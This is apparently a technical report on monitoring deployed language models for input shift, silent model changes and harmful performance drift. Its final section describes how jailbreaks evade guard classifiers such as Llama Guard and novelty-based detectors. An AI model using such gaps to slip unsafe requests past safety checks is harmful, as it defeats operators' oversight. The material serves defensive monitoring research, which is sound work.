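The energy score uses the model's logits, the raw scores z_i that it converts into probabilities:

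E = −ln Σ exp(z_i).

Two inputs with the same confidence can have different energies, and higher energy is supposed to indicate a more novel input. Suppose a model with three options gives one prompt the logits (10, 5, 5) and another (3, −2, −2). The confidence is 98.7% for both prompts, because only the differences between logits affect the probabilities. But the energies are about −10.0 and −3.0, so the second prompt looks more novel.

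Using energy on a language model has two problems. An API customer can't compute it from log-probabilities, because converting logits to probabilities removes their overall level, so even a complete list of log-probabilities always gives an energy of zero. The usual training loss also depends only on the probabilities, so training doesn't directly lower the energy of familiar prompts. An operator who hosts the model should test whether energy separates known novel prompts from familiar ones before relying on it.

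### Refusals, length and the meaning of answers

The refusal rate is the share of prompts the model declines to answer. It is easy to understand and can rise when users start making more forbidden requests. With 1,000 prompts in each sample, a test at the 5% level detects a rise from 2% to 4% about 75% of the time. But most new uses are harmless and don't cause refusals. A successful jailbreak doesn't cause one either, so the refusal rate could fall as attackers improve.

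Response length can show a change in the kind of work people want done. For example, answers will get longer if customers move from asking about orders to asking for complaint letters. But response length won't show a change from letters to poems of the same length. A limit on response length can also hide growth, because every answer that reaches the limit has the same length.

Embeddings of responses capture topic and gist, as embeddings of prompts do, but they may be less sensitive to how users write. "How do I descale the kettle?" and "wats the best way 2 get limescale out" should get similar answers, so a move towards informal spelling might hardly change the response embeddings. That suits an operator who is interested in topics but not one who wants to know how people phrase their requests. Ren, Luo and colleagues found that vectors from the model's output detected unfamiliar news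 articles better than vectors from its input, but their model wrote summaries, which repeat much of the input's content.

### Different prompts with similar answers

In many tasks, the answer reveals little about the prompt. "Can I put the kettle in the dishwasher?" and "Can I take these painkillers with alcohol?" might both get the answer "No". A monitor that uses only the answers can't detect a shift from one question to the other.

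*Embedding Trajectory for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls this "pattern collapse". For example, "1 + 3" and the integral of x from 1 to 3 both have the answer 4. Even different answers are built from the same few tokens. The paper reports 107 distinct tokens in about 5,200 tokens of answers to algebra problems, compared with 1,832 in 5,000 tokens of translations.

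They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on simple arithmetic word problems and then tried to detect two kinds of novel problem. One kind came from harder areas, such as geometry and number theory, and the other from different collections of word problems. The table gives average AUROC.

| Novelty score | Harder mathematics | Other word problems |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.787 | 0.601 |
| Perplexity of the answer | 0.856 | 0.594 |
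| Distance between input vectors | 0.759 | 0.603 |
| Distance between output vectors | 0.749 | 0.445 |
| Changes across layers | 0.988 | 0.926 |

The distance between output vectors did worse than chance on the other word problems. Collapse can't be the whole explanation, because the input vectors also did poorly. Embeddings seem to represent mathematical expressions badly. In one example, the embedding of "2+3+4=?" had a cosine of 0.83 with that of an algebraic expression containing powers of x and y, but only 0.65 with that of "8-0+9=?". The results also vary between models, and with GPT-2 XL, output vectors reached 0.793 on the other word problems.

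The best method in the table uses the model's activations as it writes the answer. It calculates the squared Mahalanobis distance d_l² from the reference data at each layer l and then averages the changes from layer to layer:

S = (1/L) Σ |d_l² − d_{l−1}²|,

where L is the number of layers. The idea is that two prompts can end up at almost the same answer but get there by different paths.

Longer answers don't necessarily solve the problem. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues replaced the final answers with full worked solutions, the AUROC for distinguishing two areas of mathematics ranged from 0.40 to 0.92, depending on the pair. The models in this study date from 2019 and 2023. A current model would solve these problems far more reliably, but its correct final answers would still be short numbers, so using a better model wouldn't prevent this kind of collapse.

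### When the model changes instead

We can infer changed inputs from changed outputs only if the model stays the same, and it doesn't always. In September 2025, Anthropic's incident report *Model output quality* (2025) announced fixes for bugs that had made some Claude models' responses worse. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* reports that these bugs in the serving infrastructure went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Fortune (2026) describes a later wave of complaints about the coding tool Claude Code and reports that some users cancelled their subscriptions.

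An operator can separate the two causes by sending old prompts to the current model. Let M₀(a|x) be the probability that the model at launch gives answer a to prompt x, and let M₁(a|x) be the same probability for today's model. If p and q are the launch-month and current distributions of prompts, the change in how often answer a occurs is

Σ p(x) [M₁(a|x) − M₀(a|x)] + Σ [q(x) − p(x)] M₁(a|x).

The first sum is the effect of the model change on the old prompts, and the second is the effect of the input shift on the current model's answers.

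Suppose the appliance company's assistant refused 2% of prompts in the launch month and refuses 5% now. The company sends the launch-month prompts to today's model, which refuses 4% of them. The model change therefore accounts for two percentage points of the increase and the new prompts for one. The test is worth running even when the live refusal rate hasn't changed, because the effects of a more permissive model and riskier prompts could cancel each other out.

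The test prompts should pass through the same system prompt, document retrieval and tools as live traffic. Otherwise, the company could edit its system prompt, see no change in the answers to the test prompts, and wrongly attribute the change in live answers to its customers' inputs.

### Tracking log-probabilities

Sending thousands of old prompts every day is expensive, but a single fixed prompt can show whether the model has changed. In their study of live endpoints, Chauvin and colleagues used the prompt "x" and the log-probabilities of the most likely first tokens of the reply. These values fluctuate even when the model is unchanged, partly because servers process requests in batches with other users' requests. The researchers therefore averaged each token's log-probability over several requests. Their statistic is

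S = (1/n) Σ |ā_i − b̄_i|,

where ā_i and b̄_i are the averages for token i in the earlier and later samples and n is the number of tokens observed. They got a p-value by randomly reshuffling the pooled requests.

The tests covered 290 altered versions of five open models with up to 8 billion parameters. The alterations included fine-tuning, adding noise to the weights and removing some of them. The table compares the method with two others that use only the text of the answers. The costs are for hourly tests at OpenAI's prices for GPT-4.1.

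| Method | AUROC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities after "x" | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| MMD on answers to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |

The method could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. It works with an arbitrary prompt because fine-tuning typically alters all of a model's weights, so even the reply to "x" changes slightly. Longer prompts raised the AUROC by only about 0.01.

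On the live endpoints, the researchers compared each window of 24 hourly readings with the 24 readings before it. They flagged a change only if the statistic was large and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models, whose users might expect more stability. Comparing neighbouring days works for sudden updates but could miss a gradual change, so an operator should also keep a fixed reference from the launch month.

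Most endpoints don't return log-probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* uses only the reply's first token, and chooses prompts for which two tokens are almost tied as the most likely. At the lowest temperature, a tiny change in the model can break the tie, so that one of the two tokens stops appearing. This method reached an AUROC of 0.9 at $2.20 a year, while the next best method without log-probabilities reached 0.61 at the same cost.

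The researchers then monitored 53 live endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. One matched a provider's public notice that it was redirecting requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model. The others are harder to confirm because providers rarely publish such notices.

These methods show that a model has changed but not what has changed or whether the change matters to users. They can also miss changes that affect only later tokens, such as a setting that makes answers shorter.

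### Comparing whole answers

Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025), in *You've Changed*, also use fixed prompts but look at complete answers. They asked models for fictional reviews, news stories and tweets, measured features such as length, sentiment and variety of vocabulary, and compared the samples with Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests. Most of their experiments used five models that OpenAI has since retired or replaced.

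To measure sensitivity, they mixed texts from text-davinci-003 with texts from its successor, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. They then tried to distinguish two mixtures in which the successor's share differed by a few percentage points. The table shows how often they succeeded.

| Feature | Texts per sample | 5 points | 3 points | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word count | 11,000 | 100% | 97% | 0% |
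| Word count | 22,000 | 100% | 100% | 84% |
| Sentiment | 11,000 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Sentiment | 22,000 | 100% | 97% | 0% |
| Embedding reduced to one number | 22,000 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Word count probably worked largely because the two models' texts differed so much in length, averaging about 284 tokens for the successor and about 107 for the older model. It would be much worse at telling apart two models that write answers of similar length. The embedding result is weak evidence against embeddings in general, because the researchers reduced each vector to a single number before testing it.

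Dima and colleagues also changed a system prompt. They had Llama 3 70B write 3,000 book reviews with the original prompt, then 3,000 more after adding an instruction to ignore the statement "You are the darkest and saddest LLM ever." Average sentiment, on a scale from −1 to 1, fell from 0.584 to 0.420, although the reviews looked normal to a reader. When the statement said "brightest and happiest" instead, the average was also lower than with the original prompt, at 0.480. The test clearly distinguished both sets from the original reviews, but because sentiment fell in both cases, the direction of the change would have been little help in identifying its cause.

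Comparing whole answers needs far more text than tracking log-probabilities, but it can reveal changes in length or tone that the first token doesn't show. An operator could check log-probabilities every hour and compare full answers only after an alarm. The prompt "x" is enough to detect most model changes, but the test prompts have to resemble what customers send if the operator wants to estimate how much of a shift in live answers comes from the model.

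## Whether measured shift predicts worse performance

An operator who has detected input shift and ruled out a change in the model still doesn't know whether the answers have got worse. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy*, call a shift benign if it has little effect on performance and harmful if it degrades performance enough to require action. They observe that most research detects shifts without assessing their effect.

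### The same shift can help or harm

In the appliance company's earlier shift, casual orders and formal repairs each grew from 25% to 40% of prompts, while casual repairs and formal orders each fell to 10%. Suppose the assistant gets half of all formal repair questions wrong and 10% of everything else. Its error rate rises from 20% to 26%. If casual repair questions have the 50% error rate instead, the same shift lowers the assistant's error rate from 20% to 14%. The total variation distance is 0.3 in both cases.

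The distance does limit the harm. Let e(x) be the probability that the model answers prompt x wrongly. If neither the model nor the correct answers have changed, the error rate changes by

Σ [q(x) − p(x)] e(x).

Because e(x) lies between 0 and 1, this sum can't exceed the total variation distance, so a distance of 0.3 allows a rise of at most 30 percentage points. But the limit applies to full prompts, so a small distance measured in a representation rules out a large rise only if the representation keeps everything that affects whether the model answers correctly.

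A small overall shift can still matter if it affects the prompts an operator cares about most. *DriftGuard* compares short character sequences in old and new comments, and adds separate monitors for attacks on people's identity and for toxic comments that the classifier misses. In its experiments, these monitors revealed risks that the overall comparison did not. The monitor for missed comments used the true labels, which a live system may not have in time.

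### Twelve distances and three tasks

In *Domain Divergences*, Kashyap, Hazarika and colleagues (2020) tested which measures of distance between domains best predict a loss of performance. They fine-tuned DistilBERT, a language model with 66 million parameters, on text from one domain, such as emails or book reviews, and tested it on text from others. The three tasks were labelling parts of speech, finding names, and judging whether reviews were positive or negative. Across 130 pairs of domains, they correlated the fall in performance with 12 distance measures.

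The first four measures in the table use word frequencies. Most of the others use activations from DistilBERT's last layer. Rényi divergence generalizes Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, Wasserstein distance is the work needed to turn one distribution into the other, and CORAL compares how the coordinates vary together.

| Measure | Parts of speech | Names | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.394 | 0.384 | 0.715 |
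| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.407 | 0.484 | 0.709 |
| Rényi divergence | 0.392 | 0.382 | 0.716 |
| Shared vocabulary | −0.437 | −0.457 | −0.568 |
| Proxy A-distance | 0.477 | 0.426 | 0.538 |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.378 | 0.463 | 0.448 |
| MMD, range over four kernels | 0.244 to 0.402 | 0.221 to 0.495 | 0.521 to 0.623 |
| CORAL | 0.349 | 0.484 | 0.267 |
| Cosine | 0.018 | 0.223 | −0.012 |

No measure was best on all three tasks. Word frequencies did surprisingly well compared with activations, perhaps because unfamiliar words cause many part-of-speech tagging errors. Kashyap and colleagues recommend the proxy A-distance when there are enough examples to train a domain classifier, and Jensen-Shannon divergence as a simple baseline. They consider cosine unreliable.

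Even the best linear correlations leave much of the variation in performance loss unexplained, since 0.71 accounts for about half of it and 0.48 for about a quarter. The sentiment results also come from only 20 ordered pairs of five kinds of review. If those pairs were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 0.39 to 0.88 for a correlation of 0.71, and from about −0.20 to 0.64 for CORAL's 0.27. The evidence against cosine is more convincing because cosine did badly on every task.

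Kashyap and colleagues also question whether each dataset is a separate domain. They measured how well the datasets separate into clusters and found that most overlapped, with many texts closer to another dataset than to their own. A company that compares "chat" with "email" could have the same problem, since customers may ask the same things through both.

### Unfamiliar prompts and harder prompts

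Performance can fall because new inputs are unlike the training data or simply because they are harder. Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, separate the two causes by adding a second model, trained on the new domain. Suppose a model trained on domain A scores 90 on A and 75 on B, while one trained on B scores 80 on B. The first model's source drop is 90 − 75 = 15 points, and its target drop is 80 − 75 = 5. The remaining 10 points reflect B's greater difficulty. In general,

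source drop = target drop + difference in difficulty,

where the difference in difficulty is the source model's score on its own domain minus the target model's score on its own.

Calderon and colleagues tested 21 models on seven tasks, across more than 14,000 domain shifts. The fine-tuned models had between 60 million and 737 million parameters. The others, which included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, received four worked examples in the prompt instead of further training. The table gives the average performance drop for the fine-tuned models, in points, and the rank correlations between each drop and the Jensen-Shannon divergence of word frequencies.

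| Task | Average drop, fine-tuned | Source drop, fine-tuned | Target drop, fine-tuned | Source drop, four examples | Target drop, four examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 3.45 | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 2.72 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Sentiment about particular features | 22.99 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| Answering questions | 0.60 | −0.02 | 0.02 | −0.04 | −0.08 |
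| Writing questions | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Summaries | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Titles | 1.24 | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.00 |

For fine-tuned models, divergence predicted the target drop better than the source drop on every task. This is to be expected mathematically, because Jensen-Shannon divergence is the same from A to B as from B to A, whereas the difference in difficulty changes sign. The two are therefore uncorrelated when a study includes every pair in both directions. Divergence can then help predict only the target drop, and differences in difficulty add noise to the source drop.

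How much performance drops at a given divergence also depends on the task. The average divergence between domains was 0.32 for the sentence-pair task and 0.27 for sentiment about particular features, but performance dropped by an average of 2.7 points on the first and 23 on the second. An operator who copies a threshold from another application could easily get too many alarms or too few.

The correlations mostly vanished for models given four worked examples, probably because there was little loss to predict, with average drops ranging from 0.13 to 3.37 points. Shift here means that the examples come from a different domain than the question. The result therefore shows that the choice of examples mattered little, but doesn't show that an assistant copes well with new kinds of question.

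These models still did much worse on hard domains. On sentiment about particular features, GPT-4's worst source drop was 28.9 points, but its worst target drop was only 6.9. Users who send harder questions get worse answers even when the target drop is small. An operator can use the target drop to judge whether examples from the new domain are likely to help, but computing it requires labelled data from that domain.

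### Shift and lost comparisons in WildChat

Seegmiller and Preum also used WildChat to test whether shift goes with worse answers. Their study, called LENS, worked as follows:

1. They took 479,000 English prompts, with the first response to each, and divided them by time, user group or place. There were 12 periods of equal size, eight groups based on when users first appeared and how often they wrote, and nine places, such as California and Tokyo.
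2. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen2.5 14B on each of 27 training sets, which gave 81 models. Each set had 10,000 prompts and responses, or 5,000 for places.
3. They formed 192 settings by pairing training sets with test prompts from a later period, another group or another place.
4. In each setting, the model answered 100 test prompts. So did an "oracle", which had the same base model but whose training prompts came from the same source as the test prompts.
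5. GPT-4o judged which answer was better.

They also measured the distance between 1,000 training prompts and 1,000 test prompts in four ways. Two of these, MAUVE and the Δ-score, used the fine-tuned model's last-layer activations. MAUVE compares the share of each set of prompts that falls in each cluster. The Δ-score is the probability that a random test prompt is at least as typical of the training prompts as a random training prompt is, so 0.5 means no shift. The other two measures were the fine-tuned model's perplexity on the test prompts and BLEU, which measures overlap in sequences of one to four words.

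As shift increases, MAUVE, Δ-score and BLEU fall and perplexity rises. The last two columns give the share of comparisons the shifted model lost to the oracle and the share it won. Most of the rest were ties.

| Training and test prompts | MAUVE | Δ-score | Perplexity | BLEU | Lost | Won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different times | 0.536 | 0.440 | 0.0100 | 0.235 | 44.4% | 37.1% |
| Different user groups | 0.609 | 0.468 | 0.0075 | 0.492 | 87.2% | 1.8% |
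| Different places | 0.052 | 0.372 | 0.0186 | 0.163 | 88.2% | 1.0% |
| Random samples | 0.962 | 0.499 | 0.0086 | 0.569 | Not reported | Not reported |

Whether user groups appear to differ depends on the measure. MAUVE falls from 0.96 for random samples to 0.61 for different groups, which indicates a large shift. Perplexity is slightly lower for different groups than for random samples, which indicates no shift. Seegmiller and Preum suggest that pretraining covered so much text that few prompts had high perplexity.

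The perplexity column is weak evidence. Its values are below 1, which is impossible for perplexity because no token has a probability above 1, so they must be on another scale that the paper doesn't explain. If they were reciprocals of perplexity, for example, higher values would mean less surprise and the ranking would reverse. Their standard deviations, between 0.01 and 0.02, are also as large as most of the differences between rows.

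The model that supplies the activations can affect the measured shift as much as the prompts do. For shifts over time, the Δ-score averaged 0.496 with Llama, which is almost no shift, but 0.418 and 0.405 with the two Qwen models. Yet the three models lost at nearly the same rate, between 43.9% and 45.1%. MAUVE varied less across the models, from 0.51 to 0.55.

Shifts over time are larger than shifts between user groups by all four measures, yet the models lost about twice as often across user groups as over time. An operator could not have used any of the measures to predict which kind of shift would lead to more losses.

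Measured shift seems to predict performance better when comparisons stay within one kind of shift. As the gap between training and test periods grew, MAUVE fell and the models lost more often. Californian and Tokyo prompts were unusually similar, with a MAUVE of 0.54, and the Tokyo models lost 77% of comparisons on Californian prompts, against an average of 88% for all pairs of places. Seegmiller and Preum say that shift and losses are frequently correlated across groups and places. However, they report no correlation coefficient for any of the four measures, so LENS doesn't establish which one predicts losses best.

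Loss rates over time also varied little between settings, with a standard deviation of about five percentage points. With 100 independent comparisons per setting, chance alone would produce about that much variation. A measure could therefore track the true loss rates well and still correlate weakly with these estimates.

### How far to trust the losses in LENS

Like Calderon and colleagues' target drop, the loss rates compare a model with an oracle, not with its own earlier performance. Two equally good models that tied as often as the models in the time settings did would each lose about 41% of comparisons, so the observed 44.4% is only a slight disadvantage. The loss rates also don't show how much worse the losing answers were.

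The oracles also differed between kinds of shift. For user groups and places, the oracle learned only from the group or place under test, while for time it learned from all periods up to the test period. When the test prompts came from period 5 and the shifted model had learned from periods 0 to 2, about half of the oracle's training examples came from those three periods. This overlap makes the two models more alike and may explain part of the gap between 44% and 87%.

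Excluding ties, the oracle won about 98% of comparisons between user groups and 99% of those between places. Better training data in some groups can't explain this, because each group served as both the training group and the test group. Judge bias toward the first answer can't fully explain it either, because the time settings used the same judge and showed no such imbalance.

Templates may be the cause. The researchers removed exact duplicates, but prompts that reuse a template with small changes would remain, and Hicke and Tomlinson found many of them in the larger version of WildChat. An oracle could have trained on near-copies of the test prompts, with good answers. It still seems surprising that this would determine the result of almost every comparison, including those on the varied prompts of low-volume users.

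Seegmiller and Preum measured the distance between random samples but do not report loss rates for models trained on those samples, which would have been a simple and helpful control. These models should win and lose about equally often, so a large imbalance would point to a problem in the training or judging. Seegmiller and Preum also used a single judge model and report no human check of its decisions.

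The findings apply most directly to small models fine-tuned on a narrow set of users. The prompts are from 2023 and 2024, and the base models are far weaker than current ones. Greater size didn't help in the study, where the 14-billion-parameter Qwen lost slightly more often than the 7-billion one. The appliance company could reasonably take LENS as a reason to test its assistant on prompts from new groups of users, but it has no basis for converting a MAUVE score of 0.6 into an expected loss of quality.

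### Looking for harm in the model's behaviour

*Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs* (Nguyen, 2026) compared inputs and outputs as predictors of wrong answers in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The input-based method trained a classifier for each model on 1,000 labelled exam questions to predict from a question's embedding whether the model would answer correctly. The output-based method used the average log-probability of the tokens in the model's answer and needed no training. The table gives the AUROC for separating correct answers from wrong ones, averaged over the models.

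| Signal | New exam questions | Trivia questions |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier on question embeddings | 0.662 | 0.546 |
| Log-probability of the answer | 0.681 | 0.782 |

The classifier had learned which regions of the embedding space contained easy exam questions, which was of little use for trivia. Even on the exam, questions that closely matched a stored collection were more likely to get wrong answers, with an AUROC of 0.41 to 0.43. Hard subjects such as law had closer matches in the collection than easier subjects did.

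Log-probability performed better, but ranking answers well within one dataset doesn't show that it can be used to monitor a whole population of prompts. Average log-probability could stay the same while the error rate rises, for example if the model starts assigning high probability to wrong answers.

*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that other signals from answers can fail in this way. Across 30 long dialogues, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 0.61 in the first five turns to 0.08 in the last twenty. A label-free measure of the answers' stability rose from 0.94 to 0.98, so it would not have revealed the decline to an operator. A measure of consistency would have revealed it late, because it eventually fell but increased between turns 6 and 15 while accuracy halved.

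*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) presents CALD, which tests how easily a model that classifies rows of a table can learn to contradict its own predictions. CALD briefly trains the model's output layer to do this on a new batch while staying accurate on a small set of labelled normal examples. These goals conflict if the batch is familiar, which keeps the loss on the labelled examples high. The conflict is weaker, and the loss falls further, when the model's predictions on the batch are uncertain. CALD repeats this training on K normal batches and raises an alarm if the new batch's loss is in the lowest fraction α of the results. With fixed settings, the false alarm rate is at most α + 1/(K + 1), or 6% for α = 5% and K = 99.

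On 14 datasets, CALD did at least as well as 15 other methods on harmful shifts and gave fewer false alarms on benign ones. The false alarm guarantee doesn't cover these main results, because the researchers chose the learning rate using data with known shifts. Their proof that harmful shifts lower the loss covers only extreme shifts, and its condition failed on all ten datasets they checked. However, the underlying conflict between the two goals behaved as expected on nine of the ten. For a language model, the method would require access to the weights and extra training for every batch, and it would probably miss the model's confident errors.

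### Estimating the error rate from a few labels

An operator can avoid inferring harm from shift by checking some of the answers. Hand-checking is expensive, and a model that checks answers makes mistakes of its own. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine the two. With n hand-checked answers and N others, their estimate of the current error rate is

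R̂ = η × (model's error rate on the N others) + (human error rate on the n) − η × (model's error rate on the n),

where "human" and "model's" refer to who checks the answers, and η controls how much weight the model's checks receive.

Suppose staff at the appliance company check 100 answers and find 20 errors. A judge model flags 14 of those 20 and no others. It also flags 12% of 1,500 further answers. With η = 1, the estimated error rate is 12% + 20% − 14% = 18%. The hand-checked answers correct for the errors the judge misses, so the estimate is right on average even if the judge is inaccurate. The standard error is about 2.5 percentage points, compared with 4 for the hand-checked answers alone.

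The best η depends on how closely the judge's verdicts track the human ones. If the two sets of verdicts are unrelated, the best η is zero, which means ignoring the judge. Zhang, Cai and colleagues estimate η only from recent data that precedes the current step, so that the estimate stays unbiased.

Their monitor is designed to detect harmful shifts, defined as those that push the average error rate since deployment above the original rate plus a tolerance. It raises an alarm when a lower bound on the current average exceeds an upper bound on the original rate plus the tolerance. The probability of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen limit, regardless of the judge's accuracy. Most of the experiments set this limit at 25%, which is lenient for a system whose alarms lead to expensive retraining.

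In the language model test, Qwen2-VL-2B answered questions from several benchmarks, and harder questions began to arrive at step 200. Each step supplied one answer with a true label and 15 without. The average error rate crossed the limit at step 280. The monitor raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 for a version that used only the true labels. Alarms came earlier with more accurate judges, on average at step 509 with a 3-billion-parameter judge and at step 450 with GPT-4.1. In a separate test on images, a method that used no new labels raised no alarm during the experiment.

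The savings are modest, and a weak judge can even delay the alarm. Subtracting the judge's error rate widens the range of values the estimate can take, which loosens the bounds, so the judge has to reduce random variation enough to make up for this.

Averaging over the whole period since deployment also makes the monitor react more slowly the longer a model has worked well. Suppose the error rate jumps from 20% to 40% and the tolerance is five percentage points. If the jump comes after 200 good steps, the true average takes about 67 more steps to cross the limit, compared with about 667 if it comes after 2,000. The operator could restart the average every month, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm.

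The hand-checked answers must also be a random sample of current traffic. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings aren't a random sample, because users choose when to rate. If annoyed users rate more often than satisfied ones, the estimated error rate will be too high, and it will rise further if more annoyed users start rating.

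## Novelty scores as detectors of jailbreaks and other unsafe conversations

Checking a random sample of answers by hand gives a good estimate of the overall error rate, but it rarely finds an attack. If one prompt in 10,000 is a jailbreak, a random sample of 100 prompts has a 99% chance of containing none. An operator who wants to catch jailbreaks needs to score every prompt.

Jailbreaks are meant to get around a model's safety training. The usual defence is a guard model, a classifier trained on labelled examples of safe and unsafe text, which can fail on attacks unlike its examples. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) gave 100 plainly worded unsafe prompts to the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama Guard, which flagged 72. After the researchers converted the same prompts into three kinds of jailbreak, Llama Guard flagged only 50, 20 and 12 respectively.

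Novelty scores might help detect unsafe conversations because they don't need labelled attacks. The hypothesis is that unsafe prompts are unusual, so a model of normal prompts will give high scores even to new kinds of attack. This method fails if attacks score like normal prompts, as fluent jailbreaks do under a perplexity filter. It also fails if harmless new prompts score as high as attacks, and few studies test for that.

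### A detector trained only on safe prompts

Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, built a detector called T3 that learns only from safe text. They argue that ordinary requests occupy a fairly compact region of embedding space, and that attackers have to leave this region to exploit a model's weaknesses. T3 works as follows:

1. Three encoders (Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, BGE-M3 and E5-Large-v2) each turn the prompt into a vector.
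2. For each encoder, T3 draws a ball around every reference vector, just large enough to hold its k nearest reference neighbours. It records whether the new prompt falls inside any of these balls, and inside how many.
3. T3 also draws a ball around the new prompt, just large enough to hold its k nearest neighbours among the other test prompts. It records whether this ball contains any reference vectors, and what share of them.
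4. The result is 12 numbers per prompt. A density model fitted to the numbers for safe prompts gives the novelty score. The study tried a mixture of Gaussians and a one-class support vector machine (SVM), which draws a boundary around the training data.

The reference sample contained about 40,000 prompts, mostly from public collections of instructions such as Alpaca and Dolly. The table compares the AUROC of T3 with those of DuoGuard (a guard model trained on labelled examples of harm) and plain Mahalanobis distance between embeddings.

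| Harmful texts | T3, Gaussian mixture | T3, one-class SVM | DuoGuard | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (offensive tweets) | 0.989 | 0.994 | 0.827 | 0.726 |
| AdvBench | 0.968 | 0.958 | 0.824 | 0.272 |
| MaliciousInstruct | 0.828 | 0.759 | 0.775 | 0.224 |
| JailbreakBench | 0.759 | 0.862 | 0.682 | 0.536 |
| HarmBench | 0.758 | 0.810 | 0.801 | 0.415 |
| BeaverTails | 0.728 | 0.608 | 0.853 | 0.252 |
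| XSTest | 0.679 | 0.580 | 0.842 | 0.229 |

T3 did very well on offensive tweets and on AdvBench, a set of 520 plainly worded harmful requests. It did poorly on BeaverTails, whose questions come from deliberate attempts to elicit unsafe answers, and on XSTest, whose unsafe prompts are close counterparts of safe ones. DuoGuard did much better than T3 on BeaverTails and XSTest.

The last column counts against the hypothesis. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC below 0.3 on four of the seven benchmarks, so harmful requests were usually closer to the centre of the safe prompts than other safe prompts were. This may be because the harmful requests are short and similar in style, while the safe instructions vary widely in length and subject. T3 probably avoids the problem because its density model can flag any unusual combination of measurements, including those of a prompt with too many close neighbours.

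T3 needs little data and fairly little compute. About 1,000 safe prompts were enough for an AUROC of roughly 0.9 on most benchmarks, and running T3 every 20 tokens while a model generated 5,000 answers added 6% to generation time.

However, half of T3's measurements depend on the other prompts in the test batch. Without those measurements, AUROC on four sets of harmful text fell from at least 0.997 to between 0.949 and 0.967. When a batch contains many similar harmful texts, they are one another's nearest neighbours, so the balls around them are small and contain few safe prompts. A single attack in a day of ordinary traffic has only ordinary prompts as neighbours, so T3 might score it quite differently.

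Ganguly and colleagues also report that T3 cuts false positive rates by up to 40 times, but their figures look like miss rates. In one test with 250 safe prompts and 46 jailbreaks that resemble students' questions, the reported false positive rate was 4.35%. That matches 2 of the 46 jailbreaks but no whole number of the 250 safe prompts. T3 probably missed two jailbreaks at a threshold that accepted 95% of safe prompts. If so, the version with a Gaussian mixture missed 16% of AdvBench and 78% of BeaverTails while flagging 5% of safe prompts.

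### Harm or the source of the data

In most of these tests, the harmful texts come from a benchmark and the safe ones from the instruction collections. A detector that only told tweets apart from instructions could therefore get a nearly perfect score on OffensEval without detecting insults. OffensEval also contains inoffensive tweets, which would be a better control, but Ganguly and colleagues used only the offensive ones.

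The same problem affects their tests on specialized subjects. T3 had an AUROC above 0.99 on harmful prompts about computer code and human resources. Since the test included no safe prompts from these fields, T3 may have detected an unfamiliar subject rather than harmfulness. When the reference sample consisted of mathematics problems, nearly all the methods in the study separated them from harmless texts about philosophy or cooking.

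WildGuardMix could have provided a fairer test because it contains both harmful and harmless prompts, including harmless ones written in the style of an attack. But the researchers again took the safe half of T3's test from the instruction collections, and they counted every attack-style prompt as harmful, even the harmless ones. T3's AUROC of 0.86 to 0.90 therefore partly reflects false alarms counted as correct detections.

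Two of the study's tests do take both kinds of text from one source. In the first, T3 learned from 3,500 harmless OR-Bench prompts that sound risky enough for models to refuse them. It then distinguished 1,500 similar prompts from 600 toxic ones with an AUROC of 0.911 or 0.934, depending on the density model. This is the study's best evidence that a novelty score can track harm, provided the reference sample includes harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. DuoGuard reached 0.931 without first learning from the OR-Bench prompts.

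The second test used HH-RLHF, a collection of paired answers in which people marked the one they preferred. Every method scored about 0.5 when preferred answers were treated as normal and rejected answers as novel. Ganguly and colleagues point out that many preferred answers contain toxic text and that the two answers in a pair may differ by a single word. Their appendix lists HH-RLHF among T3's training sources, so the reference sample in the main tests may not have been entirely safe either.

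Labelled training data doesn't remove the problem. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) evaluates classifiers of malicious prompts by leaving out one dataset at a time. Of its 17 datasets, six contain only malicious prompts and five contain only benign ones. A classifier trained and tested on a random mixture could label every prompt in these 11 datasets correctly by recognizing which dataset it came from. Leaving out a dataset prevents this, because the classifier is tested on a source it didn't see in training.

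A detector can also seem to recognize an attack when it has only learned to recognize the request that the attack contains. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), which tests detectors on 12 families of jailbreak, found that the published examples of one attack nearly all contained the same underlying request. The study therefore combined the attack with 850 different requests and also tested those requests without the attack. For its harmless prompts, it used real conversations from WildChat as well as curated instructions. An operator can do better by using harmless prompts from its own traffic.

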